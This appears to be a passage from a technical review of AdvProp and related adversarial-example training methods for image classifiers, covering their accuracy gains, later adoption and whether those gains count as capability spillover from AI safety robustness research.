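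Li and colleagues doubled the baseline's epochs to roughly match the compute used by shape-texture training, though this leaves out the compute needed to redraw the images. The longer training did not improve ResNet-50 or ResNet-101, but it raised ResNet-152 from 78.6% to 79.1%, reducing the method's gain on that network from 1.2 to 0.7 points. DAT takes 3.5 times the compute of ordinary training, and Mao and colleagues give no result for an ordinary network trained that long.

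### Whether the attack causes the gain

DAT changes the training images even without an attack, since the tokenizer redraws them. Mao and colleagues separated the two effects on ResNet-50:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.13% | 36.17% | 24.09% |
| Redrawn, no attack | 76.38% | 38.41% | 24.62% |
| Redrawn, 3.8% of words changed at random | 76.47% | 40.19% | 26.17% |
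| Redrawn, 3.8% of words changed by the attack | 76.52% | 41.90% | 27.27% |

The attack raised clean accuracy by only 0.05 points more than random changes did, or about 25 images. It helped more on renditions and sketches. Even the gain from redrawing is doubtful, because the baseline may have been trained differently. Its scores match those of the public torchvision network, while Mao and colleagues trained their own networks with a different library.

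Tokens might also explain part of DAT's gain on ViT-B/16. In *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, adding tokens to the pixel input raised a ViT's accuracy from 78.73% to 79.48% without any attack, though tokens alone gave 78.67%. The comparison is only approximate because that network also used tokens at test time, which DAT does not.

Bai and colleagues tested their frequency hypothesis by filtering the perturbations. ViT-B/16 reached 81.9% with low-frequency perturbations, 83.0% with high-frequency ones and 83.2% with no filter, so the final version of HAT uses none. Most of PyramidAT's clean gain came from coarse perturbations, which seems to contradict the HAT result. But PyramidAT's coarse perturbations could change a pixel value by up to 120, while HAT's low-frequency ones came from an attack with a radius of 2. Coarse changes may need to be large to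 help.

The shape-texture results weaken the case that AdvProp's gains on ResNets depend on adversarial examples. Without adversarial examples, Li and colleagues gained 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 points on ResNet-50, -101 and -152, at least as much as AdvProp's 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. ResNet-50's corruption error fell by 10%, close to the 11% typical of AdvProp. The accuracy gains did depend on the labels, since accuracy did not rise on any of the three networks when Li and colleagues labelled the same images by shape alone.

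### Object detection

An object detector names the objects in an image and draws a box around each. It is usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) adapts AdvProp to this task. The training loss has one part for the class and one for the box. Attacking their sum works less well because the two gradients can conflict, so the method attacks each part separately with one step, keeps whichever image raises the total loss more, and trains on it with auxiliary batch norm layers.

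The tests used six sizes of EfficientDet, a detector family built on EfficientNet, on the COCO dataset. The first pair of columns shows results for detectors that started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, and the second pair for detectors that started from random weights.

| Detector | Pre-trained, ordinary (mAP) | Gain | From scratch, ordinary (mAP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D0 | 34.3 | +0.4 | 33.4 | +0.5 |
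| D1 | 40.2 | +0.3 | 36.6 | +1.3 |
| D2 | 43.5 | +0.3 | 38.2 | +1.8 |
| D3 | 46.8 | +0.8 | 41.7 | +2.1 |
| D4 | 49.3 | +0.5 | 44.6 | +1.6 |
| D5 | 51.3 | +0.5 | 46.5 | +1.7 |

The gain of 1.1 mAP reported in the abstract also includes the effect of AutoAugment. For the pre-trained detectors, Chen and colleagues chose between a targeted and an untargeted attack based on the resulting score on clean images. The untargeted attack lowered the scores of D0, D1 and D2 by 0.1 to 0.3.

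They also trained the baseline for three times as many epochs to match their estimate of the method's compute. This raised D1 to 40.3 mAP and D3 to 47.0, compared with 40.5 and 47.6 with adversarial examples. The remaining gains of 0.2 and 0.6 mAP may be slightly overstated, because the threefold estimate allows for one attack per image and the method's two should take more compute.

Mao and colleagues tried the method on four small detectors, and mAP changed by −0.07, +0.32, −0.18 and +0.39. DAT improved all four, by 0.11 to 0.91. *IPG* (2025) tested adversarial patches, which are conspicuous patterns pasted onto part of an image, and reports that training on equal numbers of clean and patched COCO images gave slightly lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. That training was intended as a defence, and a visible patch is very different from a change of one unit per pixel.

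Using adversarial examples only in ImageNet pre-training has given conflicting results. Chen and colleagues found that AdvProp's advantage disappeared after they fine-tuned the network on COCO. Bai and colleagues found that HAT's advantage remained, with gains of 0.4 to 0.9 in box precision for three Swin networks. Rebuffi and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on five smaller classification datasets, where mixed pre-training raised average accuracy from 87.35% to 88.40%. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 300 epochs, which may have erased AdvProp's advantage, but the studies also used different architectures and attacks.

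### Medical images and vision-language models

Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, trained networks with auxiliary batch norm layers on chest X-rays, CT slices and knee MRI scans. They found no significant difference from ordinary training in the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a network ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, the network with auxiliary layers was slightly worse for three conditions, including an enlarged heart.

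Their explanation for the accuracy cost of pure adversarial training starts from an approximation for small perturbations:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y) \approx L(x,y) + \delta^{*\top}\nabla_x L + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{*\top} H\,\delta^{*}$$

Here δ* is the worst perturbation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The two added terms penalize the loss's steepness and curvature, so the network becomes less sensitive to every small change in the image, including faint details that separate one disease from another. With auxiliary layers, the penalty acts on the shared weights but not on the main batch norm layers, which may be why accuracy recovers. The benefit in this work was interpretability. Six radiologists rated maps of the pixels that influenced each X-ray prediction, on a scale from 0 (useless) to 5, and the average rating rose from 0.57 to 2.69.

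*Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* also found no gain. On kidney cancer images, AUC was 0.960 with ordinary training, 0.954 with adversarial training and 0.946 with auxiliary batch norm layers. The difference between 0.960 and 0.946 was not statistically significant.

Recent work on vision-language models, which process images and text together, mostly aims at defence. *AdPO* (2025) compared image encoders for such models and found that the original CLIP encoder, which has no adversarial training, typically gave the best results on clean images. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) trained a CLIP model on adversarial images from the start, using web-scale data. Its abstract reports better recognition than "baselines" but doesn't specify whether these include ordinary models, so it doesn't establish a gain over ordinary training.

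### Small datasets and overfitting

Rebuffi and colleagues obtained the clearest gains outside ImageNet by training a ViT-S with two classification tokens from scratch on seven smaller datasets. They tried perturbation radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Radius 2 | Best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.48% | 99.67% | 99.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.63% | 97.07% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-100 | 79.21% | 81.02% | 81.27% |
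| SVHN (house numbers) | 97.88% | 98.14% | 98.38% |
| SUN-397 (scenes) | 65.24% | 67.27% | 67.32% |
| RESISC-45 (aerial images) | 94.03% | 95.20% | 95.20% |
| DMLab (3D game scenes) | 55.66% | 57.99% | 58.94% |

Accuracy improved on all seven datasets at a radius of 2, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing a radius for each one. The error on CIFAR-10 fell by 45%, compared with 5% for the same method on ImageNet with ViT-B/16. At a radius of 8, accuracy fell by 1.70 points on SVHN and 2.02 points on DMLab. Rebuffi and colleagues did not compare these networks with ordinary ones trained for longer. An ordinary ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet reached 98.68% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning, so adversarial examples provided only part of the gain possible with more data.

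Training on random fractions of one dataset isolates the effect of dataset size better than comparing different datasets, which also differ in many other ways. When Bai and colleagues did this with ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, HAT's gain rose from 1.2 points on the full set to 7.1 on an eighth of it. In single-class detection, Chen and colleagues gained 3.3 mAP for doughnuts (1,585 training images), 0.6 for trucks (6,377) and 0.3 for people (66,808). *Shapes are not enough* (2026) also found that adversarial augmentation helped most when data were limited, with an average gain of about one point of AUC over ten runs.

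Ordinary augmentation can also help more on small datasets than on ImageNet. Yoo and Yoon found that RandAugment raised accuracy by 5.52 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.38 on CIFAR-100 but lowered it by 0.63 on ImageNet. Large gains from adversarial examples on small datasets could therefore be a general effect of regularization.

Han and colleagues concluded from tests on medical X-rays that adversarial training needs large datasets to match the accuracy of ordinary training. They had cut their 191,027 training X-rays to 10% and 1%, where a regularizer should have helped most. Pneumonia, present in only 2.4% of the X-rays, was among the conditions where adversarial training did worse. Even when data is scarce, adversarial training may not improve accuracy if the perturbations hide details that matter for the task.

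Overall, the gain seems more likely to depend on overfitting than to reflect a general improvement in image recognition. Networks that don't overfit badly may also benefit, since HAT still gained about 0.8 points on full ImageNet with strong augmentation and equal compute. Dataset size is also only an indirect measure of overfitting. A direct test would check whether networks with a larger gap between training and test accuracy gain more.

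## Later use in released models, accuracy records and training recipes

AdvProp's 85.5% accuracy record for training on ImageNet alone was beaten within four months. The released networks stayed in use much longer, and a developer was still running one in 2026. The training method never became standard, and the best-known ImageNet recipes since 2020 leave out adversarial examples. Neither the lost record nor the low uptake shows that the accuracy gain would disappear on a newer network.

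### The record without extra data

In November 2019, an EfficientNet-B8 trained with AdvProp reached 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues noted that this was higher than the accuracy of a network pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. That network had 829 million parameters, while B8 had 88 million.

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, reached 85.7% by fine-tuning AdvProp's B8, so by March 2020 the record was at least that high. Their method, FixRes, corrects a mismatch in how large objects appear in training and test images. Training usually resizes a random region of each photograph, while testing uses a centre crop, so objects tend to look larger in training. FixRes retrains only the classifier or a few top layers at the resolution used for testing. For B8, that resolution rose from 672 to 800 pixels.

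All nine FixRes networks trained without extra data, including the one that overtook AdvProp, started from AdvProp weights. The results therefore don't show whether a B8 trained without AdvProp would have done as well after the same fine-tuning.

The improvement is doubtful. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues put the variation between training runs at about 0.1 points, half the size of the gain. On ImageNet-V2, the fresh test set, fine-tuning lowered B8 from 76.1% to 75.9% and B7 from 76.1% to 75.8%. According to the abstract, the improvement remains on ImageNet-V2, but this is true only for B0 to B5, not for the three largest networks. AdvProp's B7 and B8 also tied on ImageNet-V2 before fine-tuning, although B8 led by 0.3 points on the validation images. The test has only 10,000 images, so differences of this size could be noise, but they do little to support the exact order at the top of the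 table.

An EfficientNet-B8 trained without adversarial examples came just as close to the record. Google released this version, which was trained on ImageNet-1K with RandAugment, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for tf_efficientnet_b8.ra_in1k*. Ross Wightman converted it for timm, his widely used library of image models, at the start of February 2020. The library's release notes, in PyPI's *(Unofficial) PyTorch Image Models*, list scores of 85.370% for the RandAugment network and 85.368% for the AdvProp one, a difference of one image out of 50,000. With Google's image preprocessing, AdvProp leads by 26 images.

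The ordinary B8 in the AdvProp paper, trained with AutoAugment, reached 84.8%. Better augmentation seems to have added about 0.6 points, nearly as much as AdvProp's 0.7, though the two B8s may also differ in other training settings. Still, the result suggests that ordinary training could come close to AdvProp's 85.5% only a few months after AdvProp set that record.

Two later networks passed the record by wider margins without using adversarial examples. NFNet, a family of convolutional networks without batch norm, reached 86.5% in February 2021, and the transformer VOLO reached 87.1% that June.

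Results from 2026 are in the same range. *ViT-5*, an updated vision transformer, reports 86.0% for its large version with 384-pixel images. *Deformba*, a network based on state space models (an alternative to attention), reports 85.4% for its base version. Its accuracy almost equals that of AdvProp's B8, although its 224-by-224-pixel images have one-ninth as many pixels as B8's.

### The record with extra data

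AdvProp never held the overall ImageNet record. The first version of the Noisy Student paper had appeared earlier in November 2019, and its final version reports 88.4%. Qizhe Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Training With Noisy Student Improves ImageNet Classification*, used ImageNet's labelled images together with 300 million unlabelled ones. The method works in three steps:

1. Train a teacher network on the labelled images.
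2. Use the teacher to assign labels to the unlabelled images.
3. Train a student network on both sets, then make it the teacher and repeat.

The first teacher was an EfficientNet-B7, and the students were EfficientNet-L2s with 480 million parameters each. The paper's supplement reports accuracy of 87.6% after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third, which used twice as many unlabelled images per labelled image. FixRes then raised accuracy to 88.5%, a change no larger than the variation between runs.

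Noisy Student's accuracy could be slightly inflated, because its developers used the ImageNet validation images to filter the unlabelled set. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues found signs of this when Noisy Student's B3 matched another semi-supervised network on the validation images but scored 0.7 points lower on ImageNet-V2. But Noisy Student's advantage over AdvProp is much too large for this to explain. On ImageNet-V2, the Noisy Student B7 reached 78.5%, 2.4 points more than the AdvProp B7.

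Later gains in top accuracy also came with much larger training sets. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* lists 89.8% for EVA, a billion-parameter transformer added in December 2022. The highest figure in Bunzel's 2026 comparison is CoCa's 91.0%, 5.5 points above AdvProp's record.

*Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% ImageNet accuracy with linear probing, which keeps the pre-trained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top. The result shows how much of ImageNet accuracy now comes from pre-training, but it is not directly comparable with results from networks that had every layer tuned on ImageNet.

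### What happened to the AdvProp weights

Google released the trained AdvProp networks in November 2019. Wightman converted them from TensorFlow to PyTorch the same month and announced a "New top-1 high!" in the notes now found in PyPI's *(Generic) EfficientNets for PyTorch*. He added them to timm a week later. The networks needed separate model names because their input pixel values must be scaled differently from those of most other EfficientNets.

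The table gives the library's test scores for the released networks on the ImageNet validation images, with Google's preprocessing. The ordinary networks used AutoAugment, except B5, B7 and B8, which used RandAugment.

| Network | Ordinary | AdvProp | Noisy Student, with extra data |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.26% | 77.51% | 78.81% |
| B1 | 79.17% | 79.53% | 81.51% |
| B2 | 80.19% | 80.42% | 82.44% |
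| B3 | 81.58% | 81.88% | 84.05% |
| B4 | 82.95% | 83.28% | 85.30% |
| B5 | 83.82% | 84.28% | 86.06% |
| B6 | 84.14% | 84.76% | 86.44% |
| B7 | 84.94% | 85.15% | 86.84% |
| B8 | 85.38% | 85.44% | none released |

The released AdvProp weights are about as accurate as the paper reports, and the networks beat their ordinary counterparts at every size. These leads don't isolate AdvProp's effect, partly because many of the ordinary networks trained without the held-out images.

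On B7, AdvProp's lead over RandAugment (0.21 points in the table) is much smaller than its lead over AutoAugment, as in the published results. MMClassification, another image-classification library, hosts its own conversions of Google's weights, and its EfficientNet page lists AdvProp 0.76 points ahead of the AutoAugment version.

Noisy Student beat AdvProp by 1.3 to 2.2 points on the eight EfficientNet sizes that had both versions. So a developer who only wanted an accurate EfficientNet had little reason to choose the AdvProp version after February 2020, when Google released the Noisy Student weights. The choice was less obvious for research that required training on ImageNet alone.

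Ordinary training soon matched AdvProp there too, at least on the smaller networks. The next table compares the AdvProp weights with later weights for the same architecture and image size, all trained on ImageNet-1K without extra data.

| Network | Image size (pixels) | AdvProp, 2019 | Later ordinary weights | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 224 | 77.51% | 77.70% | 2020 |
| B0 | 224 | 77.51% | 78.58% | 2024 |
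| B1 | 240 | 79.53% | 80.41% | 2024 |
| B2 | 260 | 80.42% | 80.40% | 2019 |
| B3 | 300 | 81.88% | 82.08% | 2020 |

The B2 result came less than two weeks after the AdvProp weights. Wightman trained the network with his own version of RandAugment and described the result as "very close to the official AdvProp ones". The 2020 results are only 0.2 points above AdvProp, but the 2024 results are 0.9 and 1.1 points above it. AdvProp improved small EfficientNets the least, so its results on them are the easiest for ordinary training to match.

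The AdvProp weights still worked in current software six and a half years after their release. In May 2026, a developer loaded the AdvProp B7 through timm and ran it on a Huawei Ascend processor, as recorded in GitCode's *tf_efficientnet_b7.ap_in1k on Ascend NPU* (2026). This single compatibility check is little evidence of how many people use the network.

### Training recipes since 2020

Much ImageNet training since 2020 has used one of a few recipes, because developers of new networks tend to reuse them. This makes networks easier to compare, but a method left out of these recipes can be missing from dozens of later papers without anyone testing it again.

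Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, retrained the original ResNet-50 with newer optimization and augmentation methods. It reached 80.4% accuracy, about 3 points more than AdvProp had achieved on that architecture. Their recipes combine RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix, without adversarial examples.

The developers of torchvision, PyTorch's image library, arrived at a similar recipe at about the same time. Their *How to train state of the art models using torchvision latest primitives* lists 600 epochs of training with Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing, which replaces the correct label with a slightly less certain one. This recipe doesn't use adversarial examples either.

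The same is true of the recipes for ConvNeXt and DeiT III, two influential networks from 2022. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network influenced by transformer designs, used settings close to those of DeiT, the 2020 recipe that had brought ViT-B/16 to 81.8%. DeiT III simplified the augmentation for vision transformers to a choice among greyscale, blur and solarization (inverting the brighter pixels), along with crops, flips and colour changes.

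In 2026, *ViT-5* still followed DeiT III with small modifications, and *Deformba* adopted the common settings from DeiT and Swin. Neither network is likely to have added a multi-step attack to every training batch, because that would be more than a small modification.

These recipes leave out adversarial examples, but none is known to have come with unfavorable test results for them. Wightman's omission is the most interesting because he knew AdvProp well. In January 2020 he had added an auxiliary batch norm layer to timm, citing the AdvProp paper. The library offers the layer for separating clean images from augmented ones, the use that Merchant and colleagues later studied. Wightman may have tried adversarial examples and dropped them, or never tried them.

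The evidence on whether newer networks still gain accuracy from adversarial examples therefore comes from researchers who work on adversarial training. The results for PyramidAT and HAT with strong recipes suggest that a smaller gain persists, but they are all from 2022. A test on a recipe like ViT-5's would be more informative than any of them.

### Why so few developers adopted the method

Chiang and colleagues give the most direct explanation, writing that AdvProp and PyramidAT have stayed out of standard training pipelines because they need up to seven times as much compute as standard training. They offer no survey or other evidence for this, and they had an interest in presenting compute as the main obstacle because they were introducing a method that needs less of it.

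Cost alone is not a convincing explanation, because developers did accept much longer training. Torchvision's 600 epochs are 5.7 times the 105 that Mei and colleagues used for an ordinary ResNet-50, not far from AdvProp's factor of seven. The 2024 weights for EfficientNet-B0 went further, with 3,600 epochs according to the label in their name. The usual schedule for an EfficientNet is 350 epochs, and B0 did best with a one-step attack, which triples the cost per epoch. In units of one ordinary epoch, the two schedules compare as follows:

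$$\text{AdvProp: } 3 \times 350 = 1{,}050 \qquad \text{2024 weights: } 3{,}600$$

The newer B0 therefore took more than three times as much compute as the AdvProp one. Developers with that much compute chose to use it for longer ordinary training. AdvProp's compute requirements may have mattered more for larger networks, where it needs more attack steps to give its best result.

The smaller gains over strong augmentation are a better explanation for that choice. RandAugment matched AdvProp on B8 and on Wightman's B2, and it needs no attack. A developer already using it could expect only a few tenths of a point more from AdvProp. This explanation is inferred from the scores, since no developer of a major recipe gives it as a reason in the sources.

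The move away from batch norm, in convolutional networks as well as vision transformers, made AdvProp harder to use as published. The timm documentation describes extensive work in early 2022 on convolutional networks with other kinds of normalization. But this can't be the main reason for AdvProp's low uptake, because developers also didn't use it when they kept batch norm, as in the ResNet-50 recipes of 2021 and the EfficientNets of 2024. For transformers, Rebuffi and colleagues had shown by 2022 that a second classification token could replace the auxiliary batch norm while adding almost no parameters.

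Large-scale pre-training further reduced the incentive to use adversarial examples. With PyramidAT and pre-training on ImageNet-21K, ViT-B/16 reached 85.35% at 512 pixels. Hugging Face lists the same architecture at 85.5% with images of only 224 pixels, after pre-training on two billion image-text pairs and fine-tuning on ImageNet-1K. At 384 pixels, with intermediate training on a 12,000-class version of ImageNet, it reached 87.2%. Pre-training had also halved PyramidAT's gain, so anyone who can download a pre-trained network can expect little benefit from adversarial examples. This explains why they are absent from the top of the accuracy table. It does not explain why they are also absent from recipes that use ImageNet-1K alone, such as those of *ViT-5* and *Deformba*.

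Convenience probably mattered as well. Google published AdvProp's weights without the training code. *EfficientNets*, the notes accompanying the release, still described the code as "coming soon" after an update in March 2020. MMClassification hosts the AdvProp weights but supports training only with AutoAugment. Anyone who wanted to train a new network with AdvProp in 2020 had to write the attack and combine it with the auxiliary layers. Alibaba's re-run suggests that this may be easy to get wrong.

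The PyTorch developers don't mention adversarial training, but the reasons they give for their choices are consistent with this. They wanted a simple recipe that would work for other networks, so they left out tricks specific to one architecture, even where these would have improved accuracy. AdvProp fits those criteria badly because it requires changes to the normalization layers and an attack whose best strength varies with network size.

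## Whether the gains count as spillover from robustness research

Few developers adopted AdvProp or PyramidAT, but both methods bear on a debate in AI safety about whether research meant to make models safer also makes them more capable. In this debate, spillover is a gain in ordinary performance that results from work on robustness. "Results from" is ambiguous, so it helps to apply four separate tests:

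- Technical descent: the method uses tools that researchers developed for defence.
- Aims: the researchers wanted robust networks, and accuracy rose as a side effect.
- Funding: money meant for robustness or safety paid for the work.
- Counterfactual: without robustness research, the gain would have come later or not at all.

### Why safety researchers watch for capability gains

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. They use the term "capabilities externalities" for capability gains that are a side effect of pursuing a safety goal. In their view, a method that makes a classifier better at spotting unfamiliar inputs without changing its accuracy is a clearer advance in safety than one that improves both.

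They therefore recommend that safety researchers measure each method's effect on both the safety goal and a proxy for general capability. One proxy they suggest is ImageNet accuracy, which AdvProp's developers set out to raise.

Some researchers say they need more capable models to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can leave capabilities to the rest of the field, which already focuses almost entirely on them. They don't consider capability gains bad in themselves.

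Their paper includes a sample risk assessment of the 2017 work in which Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack for training. Hendrycks and Mazeika see its safety value in a future where one AI system pursues a goal and another network scores how well it does. The first system might exploit errors in the scoring network much as an attacker would, so the scoring network has to be robust. They write that the work "does not advance capabilities and in fact implementing it reduces them". They mention that adversarial training had improved some language models, but call this a one-off with limited potential for further gains, and don't count it because it wasn't part of the 2017 work.

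The assessment doesn't mention AdvProp, which had used the same attack to raise ImageNet accuracy more than two years earlier. Its answer is defensible for the 2017 work alone. But if a method's effect on capabilities includes what other researchers build from it, AdvProp belongs in the assessment, because it improved one of the measures that Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

An earlier research agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), pays less attention to this side effect. It lists resistance to attack as an open safety problem and suggests better adversarial training and data augmentation as ways to improve it. It focuses on problems that seem likely to get harder, whether because of greater capabilities or for other reasons, but it doesn't set an explicit rule against raising capabilities. It also treats robustness to rare and unusual events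 as a safety problem, so accuracy on images unlike the training data would count as a safety goal.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. Where the two rise together, a developer can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety, the practice the title refers to. For image classifiers, they used ImageNet accuracy as the measure of capability and compared its ranking of 63 adversarially trained networks with each benchmark's ranking. On a scale from −100% (opposite rankings) to 100% (identical rankings), the correlation was −41.8% for resistance to PGD at a radius of 8 and 97.9% for ImageNet-A, the set of difficult but unmodified photographs.

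By this measure, resistance to attack is clearly distinct from capability, while ImageNet-A scores are nearly interchangeable with ordinary accuracy. The negative correlation doesn't rule out spillover, because it comes from finished networks that were all trained as defences, among which the more accurate ones tended to be less robust. AdvProp uses a technique from defence research only to improve accuracy, and a correlation between benchmarks doesn't measure that kind of transfer.

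Ren and colleagues also collect informal arguments about whether robustness research adds to capabilities. One argument against is that resistance to poison doesn't make a person more intelligent. An argument for is that a more robust model must have better internal representations, which would help it generalize. Ren and colleagues call all these arguments dubious and prefer measurement. AdvProp partly supports both sides. Training on adversarial examples improved the weights used for clean images, but the network that benefits need not be robust.

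### Technical descent

Both methods build on defence research. Xie et al. credit their attack to Mądry et al., and their mixed objective to Goodfellow et al. and Kurakin et al. Herrmann et al. also used PGD, and adopted random targets from Kurakin et al. The auxiliary batch norm closely resembles the separate batch norm layers that Cihang Xie and Alan Yuille used to make networks more robust.

Fast AdvProp, the version that needs no more compute than ordinary training, draws even more on robustness research. Mei and colleagues took two of its main ways of saving compute, reusing gradients and using a single attack step from a random start, from researchers who were trying to make defences faster to train. They took another component, shuffling images between GPUs, from self-supervised learning rather than from work on defences.

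It is less clear how much AdvProp's gains depend on PGD. A single attack step produced most of the gain on EfficientNet-B7, so an attack close to the one Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014 would have achieved most of it. Gains on vision transformers may depend more on the later work, since a one-step attack lowered accuracy in experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues.

Goodfellow and colleagues presented mixed training as a regularizer as well as a defence. AdvProp and PyramidAT therefore did come out of robustness research, but they build partly on a method that was also meant to improve accuracy from the start.

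### The researchers' aims

AdvProp's gains don't count as spillover if the project itself must have aimed at robustness. Xie and colleagues say they want to use adversarial examples to improve accuracy "rather than focusing on defending against adversarial examples". Consistent with this aim, before testing they discarded the layers trained only on adversarial images, and they reported no tests on attacked images.

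AdvProp's developers are harder to classify than the project because they pursued accuracy and defence at almost the same time. Xie had already worked on two defences for ImageNet networks, including feature denoising. In 2020, the year after AdvProp, five of its six developers published *Smooth Adversarial Training*, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as an example of designing networks to resist attack. The group's experience with defence probably helped them with AdvProp.

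Whether PyramidAT counts as robustness research depends on what "robustness" means. Herrmann and colleagues write of AdvProp's developers that "they do not concern themselves with adversarial robustness, and neither do we". But PyramidAT's developers did want networks to cope with unusual images, so that the networks could be used reliably in the real world. Hendrycks and colleagues count that as a safety goal. Even so, the PyramidAT researchers set out to improve clean accuracy together with accuracy on unusual images, so the gain in clean accuracy was not a side effect.

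### Funding

The original AdvProp work depended largely on Google. Four of the six researchers worked there, and Xie did the research during an internship. The US Office of Naval Research, which funds a wide range of science, also partly supported Xie and Yuille. The acknowledgements give an award number but no purpose, so it is unclear from them whether the Navy was paying for robustness, better image recognition or something else. Judging by its number, the award appears to date from 2015, well before the project.

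Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker with a programme on risks from advanced AI, recommended $265,000 over three years to the University of California, Santa Cruz, where Xie had become a professor. The grant was meant to support his early-career research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety". In its notice of a follow-up grant, Open Philanthropy dates this support to January 2021, 14 months after AdvProp appeared, so the grant can't have paid for the original method.

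A January 2021 grant from Open Philanthropy may have helped pay for Fast AdvProp. Mei and colleagues acknowledge a Navy award and state that a gift grant from Open Philanthropy supported Xie. They don't identify the grant, but the one from January 2021 fits. The follow-up grant, $114,000 for two graduate students in Xie's laboratory, came too late, since Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* dates the award to January 2023.

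This is the best documentary evidence that safety funding supported work on ImageNet accuracy, but the 0.3-point gain on ResNet-50 could be due to chance. The larger gains on corrupted images and renditions are closer to the grant's purpose. The acknowledgement lists the grant as support for Xie but doesn't specify how much of it went to this project.

Ren and colleagues warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capability work as safety work in grant applications. Nothing in these documents suggests this happened here. Xie had worked on defences for years before the first grant, and the safety wording seems to be the funder's own. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase in a grant of $330,792 to Stanford for Dimitris Tsipras, who had helped prove that robustness and accuracy can conflict.

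Herrmann and colleagues worked at Google Research and trained their networks on Google's own chips. PyramidAT therefore looks like a company project, with no sign that a safety funder was involved.

### Whether the gain would have come anyway

For a capability gain to matter to safety, it has to make models better than they would otherwise have been. If A is the best accuracy available at time t, the spillover is

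$$S(t) = A_{\text{actual}}(t) - A_{\text{without}}(t)$$

where "without" refers to a world that had no robustness research. Nobody can observe that world, but the accuracy of networks trained without adversarial examples gives a rough substitute.

When AdvProp set its record of 85.5%, the best comparable result from ordinary training was 85.0%, so S was about half a point. Within three months, Google released a B8 trained with RandAugment, which reduced S to nearly zero. AdvProp's developers had built B8 for their own experiments, but they followed a published scaling rule, so other researchers could have built it too.

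PyramidAT adds even less to clean accuracy by this measure, because a better ordinary training recipe had already brought the same ViT-B/16 to almost that accuracy.

These comparisons cover the best available results and don't measure what adversarial examples add to a given recipe. Adversarial examples still give strong recipes some gain, although Chiang and colleagues and other teams found much less than the original 1.79 points. The most persuasive evidence is HAT's 0.8-point gain over ordinary training with the same compute. Adversarial examples may therefore still make a ViT-B/16 more accurate than ordinary training does.

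Someone might have invented adversarial augmentation even without a field devoted to defence. Miyato and colleagues had shown that it could improve accuracy, and automated searches for better augmentation were already popular in 2019. But results on ImageNet had been discouraging since 2016, and researchers interested only in accuracy had little reason to keep trying. Researchers working on defences did, and they worked out how to run multi-step attacks on ImageNet at scale. Robustness research therefore probably brought AdvProp forward, perhaps by years, though it brought the best available accuracy forward by only a few months.

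### Better on unusual images, still easy to attack

Hendrycks and Mazeika care about the balance between safety and capability, so they might accept a small capability gain if it came with a larger safety gain. AdvProp's results on harder test sets of unusual images allow a rough check of that balance. Replacing an ordinary EfficientNet-B5 with an ordinary B7 raised clean accuracy by about as much as adding AdvProp to B7 did. If AdvProp only increased capability, the two changes should also have had similar effects on the harder test sets.

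| Change | Clean accuracy (points) | ImageNet-A (points) | ImageNet-C (reduction in mCE) | Stylized-ImageNet (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary B5 to ordinary B7 | +0.8 | +8.3 | 2.9 | +1.0 |
| Ordinary B7 to AdvProp B7 | +0.7 | +7.0 | 6.5 | +4.8 |

On ImageNet-A, AdvProp helped no more than a larger network would, which agrees with the 97.9% correlation that Ren and colleagues found. The 7-point gain is therefore weak evidence of any benefit beyond higher accuracy. On corrupted and restyled images, AdvProp helped far more than the larger network did. That comparison somewhat favours AdvProp, because both tests used small images, which probably hurt B7 more than B5.

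PyramidAT shows a similar pattern on renditions. In Herrmann and colleagues' experiments, moving from a plain ViT-B/16 to a well-regularized one raised clean accuracy by 7.10 points and ImageNet-R accuracy by 11.17. Adding PyramidAT then raised clean accuracy by only 1.79 points but ImageNet-R accuracy by 9.42.

Rebuffi and colleagues trained two-token networks that classified about half of the attacked images correctly with the adversarial token. The networks had almost no resistance to attack with the clean token, which gives the higher accuracy on clean images. AdvProp networks also run in clean mode after training.

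Whether these methods made networks safer depends on the hazard. A classifier in a roadside camera might cope better with fog or a noisy sensor, but someone who deliberately altered its input could probably still fool it. Hendrycks and Mazeika value adversarial robustness mainly as protection against systems that search for a network's errors, and better accuracy in fog does little to provide that protection.

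Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that developers will adopt more safety features if these reduce performance less. This is a possible defence of AdvProp, which adapts a set of auxiliary layers to adversarial images without lowering the network's normal accuracy. But these layers only give protection when a developer uses them, and with them B7's accuracy on clean images was 1.2 points lower than with ordinary training.

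### Spillover, borrowing or a shared tool

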